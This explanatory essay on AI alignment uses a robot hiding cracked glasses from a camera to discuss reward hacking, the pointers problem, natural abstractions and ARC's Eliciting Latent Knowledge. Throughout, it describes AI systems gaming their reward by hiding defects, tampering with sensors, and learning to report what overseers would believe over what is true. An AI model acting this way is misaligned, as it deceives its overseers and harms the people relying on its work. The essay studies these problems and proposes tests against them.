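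Suppose an undamaged glass is worth 1 point to her and a cracked one −4. Out of 1,000 glasses, 20 are cracked, and half of the cracks face away from the camera. Then 990 glasses look fine, and 10 of those, or about 1%, are cracked. Her best estimate of the value of a glass that looks fine is 0.99·1 + 0.01·(−4), or about 0.95. Suppose the robot's reward is her estimate minus a penalty for time, which is 0.01 for turning a glass and 0.1 for fetching another one.

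| What the robot does with a cracked glass | Owner's estimate from the image | True value to her | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the crack in view | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Turns the crack away from the camera | 0.95 | −4 | 0.94 |
| Replaces it with an undamaged glass | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 |

The robot turns the crack out of view, just as it learned to hide a glass's rim from the fragility detector. In Wentworth's own example, an AI system shows a person pictures of possible worlds, and she gives low ranks to those with mass graves in the news. The system may learn that she prefers mass killings that nobody reports.

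A better model of the owner's judgement wouldn't fix this. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), points out that even a perfect model of what people approve of selects options that look good but may not be. Asking the owner to rank the robot's actions instead of images helps only if she can predict their effects. She can probably predict the result of "turn the glass 90 degrees", but not of a long list of motor commands.

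The robot could instead try to maximise the true value, but then it has to know what "cracked" refers to. All ordinary glass has microscopic flaws in its surface, and a very detailed model might represent thousands of them without having a variable for "crack". The robot may predict badly when the glass will break if it uses the owner's simpler model, but to use the detailed one it needs a rule for which flaws she would count as cracks. Wentworth calls the difficulty of matching one model's concepts to another's the pointers problem. Sometimes no match exists, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

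Her behaviour can't fully answer the question either, because she acts on her estimates, not the facts. Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. He argues that human values have a generative structure, which would let a system work out some values from others. If the owner dislikes cut fingers and puddles, for example, she presumably dislikes a hidden crack, even if she has never come across one. This is a promising answer to the complaint that her labels never covered hairline cracks, but the robot still wouldn't know whether this particular glass has one.

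### Would another mind have the same concept?

Wentworth thinks that some matches will be easy to find. Trees recur all over the Earth, and looking at one helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which he discusses in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), holds more generally that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise the information that matters at a distance and leave out details that don't.

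A crack in a glass is a good candidate for a natural concept. The exact positions of the glass's atoms make almost no difference to anything across the room, but a crack can determine whether the glass leaks, how it sounds when someone taps it and whether it survives hot water. Representing the crack would probably help a network that had to predict all of these. Fragility also helps predict many different events, so it may be a natural concept even though nobody can define it neatly.

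Some critics of the hypothesis expect an AI system to share human concepts for electrons and other parts of the natural world, but to differ more in concepts that depend on what an agent can do or on how its own mind works. Wentworth himself, in the discussion under Grace's post, thought that values differ from trees in this way. A model can predict what happens to a falling glass without representing what anybody wants. So "cracked" may be a natural concept even though "too damaged to give to a guest" depends on the owner.

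A subtler objection is that some unintended concepts are just as useful to a network as the intended one. A concept of "cracked" helps it predict the owner's labels, but a concept of "looks cracked to the owner" helps even more. Better networks will represent both concepts more clearly, so progress in AI doesn't automatically favour the intended one.

### Asking the network what it knows

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this rivalry using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video the second network scores highest. Those actions might stop a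 thief, but they might also let the thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera, if the resulting video looks just as good.

But the first network must in some sense represent the tampering to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train the network to report such facts. The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a part that reads the network's internal values and answers questions. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't check.

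Suppose the robot's camera briefly recorded the far side of the glass while the gripper turned it. The prediction network uses that view to forecast a puddle when someone fills the glass. The owner trains a reporter to answer "Is this glass cracked?" Training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the prediction network represents about the glass, or a human simulator, which reports what the owner would conclude from the image she sees.

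| Glass | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | "No" | "No" |
| Crack in view | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Crack facing away | "Yes" | "No" |

If the training data includes only glasses like those in the first two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. Mistakes in the labels can make training favour the human simulator. If the owner labels all 1,000 of her glasses from the image alone, she marks the 10 with hidden cracks as undamaged. The direct translator's answers then differ from 10 of the labels, while the human simulator's match all of them.

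The simplest remedy is to add more sensors. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but not enough, since a sufficiently capable system might fool every sensor, and they would rather not depend on an arms race with their own AI. This worry seems excessive for a household robot. A second camera, or a program that rotates every glass by a random amount before taking the picture, would catch most hidden cracks. The argument matters more for systems whose plans are too complicated for people to follow.

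The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a proposal to favour the direct translator using pairs of situations that look identical on camera but differ in reality. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, so training can reward reporters whose answers differ. This rules out a reporter that uses only the image, but a reporter could still pass by responding to some other difference between the two situations. The Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later attempt to tell whether the diamond really stays in the vault or only appears to, by flagging normal-looking predictions that the network reached in an abnormal way.

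None of these methods can recover information that the network never had. If the crack always faced away from the camera and affected no other sensor, even an honest reporter could report only that about 1% of such glasses are cracked.

### What evidence would settle the disagreements?

Few people in this debate now deny that networks recognise many human concepts in ordinary cases. One disagreement between optimists and pessimists is whether those concepts stay accurate when a system is trained hard to score well on them. To test this in a kitchen, researchers could give a robot 100 cracked glasses, turned at random so that about 50 cracks face away from the camera, and train it on a strong vision-language model's judgement of the final image. If about 50 cracks still faced away after training, that would support the optimists, but if 90 did, the robot would have learned to hide them. The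 experiments on over-optimisation support the pessimists when the reward stays fixed, though larger reward models and more data help, which fits Grace's view that learned values can be good enough in practice.

Whether a system pursues a concept or only recognises it is harder to test, because both kinds of system behave the same whenever people can check the result. To tell them apart, researchers need a hidden way to check cases where cheating would earn more reward and the system predicts that nobody will notice. In the same kitchen, they could tap each glass after the robot had finished and listen for the dull sound of a crack. A robot that replaced cracked glasses only when the camera could see the crack would have learned the wrong goal.

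If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training data should develop similar internal variables for "cracked", and changing that variable should change a network's predictions about leaks and sounds in the expected way. To be relevant to alignment, a study testing this would also have to show that researchers can tell this variable apart from the one for "looks cracked to a person".

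Grace and her critics also disagree about whether people will have time to fix mistakes. For the robot, that depends on how long a hidden crack goes unnoticed, how long retraining takes and how many glasses the robot handles in the meantime, which can all be measured. If a crack leaks within a day, the mistake is easy to correct. If the robot washes dishes for a thousand restaurants and the cracks take a year to show, the mistake will have spread to every restaurant before anyone finds it.
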